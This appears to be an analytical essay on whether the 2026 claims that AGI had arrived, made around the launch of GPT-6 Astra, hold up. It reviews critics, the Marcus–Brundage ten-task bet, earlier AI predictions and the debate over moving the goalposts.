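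*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on their reply in Nature. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible, reliable competence in new situations, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with success on benchmarks. One of their examples is an experiment in which people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The final ratings often agreed, but people tended to withhold judgement when evidence was thin, while models gave confident answers even when the input described the evidence as uncertain.

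This is evidence that the models reached their ratings differently, and that the difference matters when evidence is poor. Quattrociocchi and colleagues' economic evidence is less convincing. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but businesses can be slow to adopt a technology however intelligent it is.

A comment on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) says that models decide legal cases more like law students than like judges, because written judgments leave out many of the real reasons for decisions. If so, text alone gives both models and law students an incomplete picture of how courts work. Nobody doubts that law students have general intelligence, so the example is better evidence that models lack experience than that they lack a capacity.

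### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September with the phrase "Welcome to the AGI era" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was more cautious at the press briefing, where he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and said it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived."

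Huang's statement is very weak evidence about Astra. Kahn (2026) reports in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* that Huang had said much the same in March, more than five months before Astra came out, so he would probably have said it in September even if Astra had been much less capable. He also has a financial interest in AI, because Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use.

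OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI governance at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the company's definitions expose serious flaws in the claims about Astra. The freelance results support her, since even the best system, one of Anthropic's models, failed most of the projects.

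The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition or a test. The society, an organisation of AGI researchers, compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed. Astra had direct results on ARC-AGI-3 and on many benchmarks of mathematics, software and computer use. The society could cite only earlier GPT models for the Turing test and for the Lovelace Test, which a machine passes by creating something that its designers can't explain by its design.

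Astra would need a robot body to attempt some of the other tests on the society's list. In the Coffee Test, a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make coffee, and in the Robot Student Test, a robot must attend university and earn a degree. Whether lacking a body counts against Astra's general intelligence depends on the embodiment hypothesis, so these tests can't settle the question for someone who rejects that hypothesis.

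Researchers who helped establish the idea of AGI disagree about what, if anything, Astra lacks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser interviewed three people with different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks that AGI arrived with the first large language models, because learning language let them do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads. Ben Goertzel finds that Astra speeds up his work but lacks a creative spark.

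Agüera y Arcas is describing breadth and Bach is describing learning efficiency, so both could be right about the same model. Goertzel's complaint is about originality, which researchers could test if he specified what would count as a creative result.

### The ten tasks

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, replied to Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* quotes him saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Marcus referred instead to ten tasks he had set in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

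In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by then. They agreed that eight would be strong evidence of generality. The systems can be tailored somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. Brundage, who bet that AI will succeed, put up $20,000 against Marcus's $2,000. At those odds, the bet makes sense for him only if he is at least 91% confident of winning. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance.

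A panel of judges will decide the bet, so any count made now is only an estimate.

| Task | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film and know when to laugh | Too little to judge |
| Explain the plot and motives in a new novel | Plausible, but reliability is uncertain |
| Write obituaries of newspaper quality without inventing facts | Plausible, but reliability is uncertain |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours | Partial, from Astra's success on ARC's simple games |
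| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | Plausible, especially with software that checks citations |
| Reliably write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | Weak, because current models still make mistakes on long projects |
| Write a Pulitzer-calibre book | No convincing example |
| Write an Oscar-calibre screenplay | No convincing example |
| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Disputed |
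| Turn published proofs into a form that a computer can check | Strong, from OpenAI's many Lean proofs |

The case that AI has passed is strong for one task and at least arguable for four more. Even if the judges accepted all five, AI would still need three more. For the last task, Marcus and Brundage suggested testing AI on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics and requiring success on all 20, so a large collection of successful proofs doesn't guarantee a pass.

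The main candidate for a great discovery is a proof OpenAI announced in September on the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. The AGI Society noted that the proof still needed independent scrutiny, and that OpenAI credited it to an internal model more capable than Astra. Astra formalised and checked the proof.

Forrester accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts, because Marcus helped write Hendrycks's definition of AGI and then turned to these harder tasks. The tasks can't be a reaction to Astra, since Marcus and Brundage published them 20 months before its release. But Forrester is right that they demand more than general intelligence. By Marcus and Brundage's own count, ordinary adults could do four, two need an expert, and four push the limits of the most proficient people. A system that did everything expected of adults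 and experts would complete six of the ten tasks and lose the bet. Failing to reach eight is therefore poor evidence that a system isn't generally intelligent.

### Predictions made in advance

In January 2022, LeCun predicted on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, however powerful, would never learn that when you push a table, an object on it moves too. His reason was that no text explains this because it is too obvious to write down.

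By the end of that year, language models could answer the question correctly. It was a weak test by then because the podcast contained the answer in words, but models also correctly answered many similar questions about everyday objects. Such success was very unlikely under LeCun's theory and likely under the prediction-at-scale hypothesis. The result is strong evidence against his premise that models can't learn from text the facts nobody bothers to state. It is much weaker evidence against his broader view that human-level intelligence needs more than text, since models still do badly on harder tests of intuitive physics.

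Supporters of scaling have had successes too. Soon after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI accurately predicted its final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. The result confirmed the scaling law for loss but not any claim about abilities.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a bolder extrapolation in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He argued from growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms that models could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. That deadline hasn't passed, but the two rejected papers in Kirgis and colleagues' study suggest that models could not yet do the job by mid-2026, at least for open-ended research.

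*The most underreported and important story in AI right now* (Marcus, February 2025) claimed that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. This fits the long period in which OpenAI's models improved greatly while their prediction loss hardly changed. But the word "pure" makes the claim easy to defend, because successes that involve training by reward don't count against it. Marcus also predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025. This prediction was riskier, and it seems to have held, since much of the best evidence in the table comes from 2026.

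Several confident optimists missed their dates. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. It also records a prediction, made at 60% confidence, that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, but none did. Navier–Stokes is one of those problems, so if OpenAI's proof survives scrutiny, the forecaster will have been wrong about the date and the model but right that AI was close to solving one. A missed date is weak evidence against a theory of intelligence unless the theory also implies how fast AI will progress.

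### Moving the goalposts

Musser writes that after each advance, such as programs winning at chess and Go, the field redefined the boundary between people and machines to keep the two apart. Sceptics reply that a test can turn out to be poor, as Hofstadter's chess test did. IEEE Spectrum's *Will We Know Artificial General Intelligence When We See It?* gives the example of Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to people's unintended cues.

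When a horse named Hans seemed to do arithmetic, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions to which they didn't know the answers, and Hans failed. Anyone who rejects a test after a machine has passed it should likewise try to explain how the machine could have passed without the ability, and then name another test that it should fail. If the machine passes that test too, the explanation was wrong.

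Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. This test would be fair only if he listed the tasks before anyone tried them on Astra, because critics who search long enough can find an odd failure in any system or person.

People who announce AGI can also change the standard for it. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which outsiders can at least try to measure. If someone instead announces AGI because they feel that the AGI era has begun, almost no test result could contradict them.
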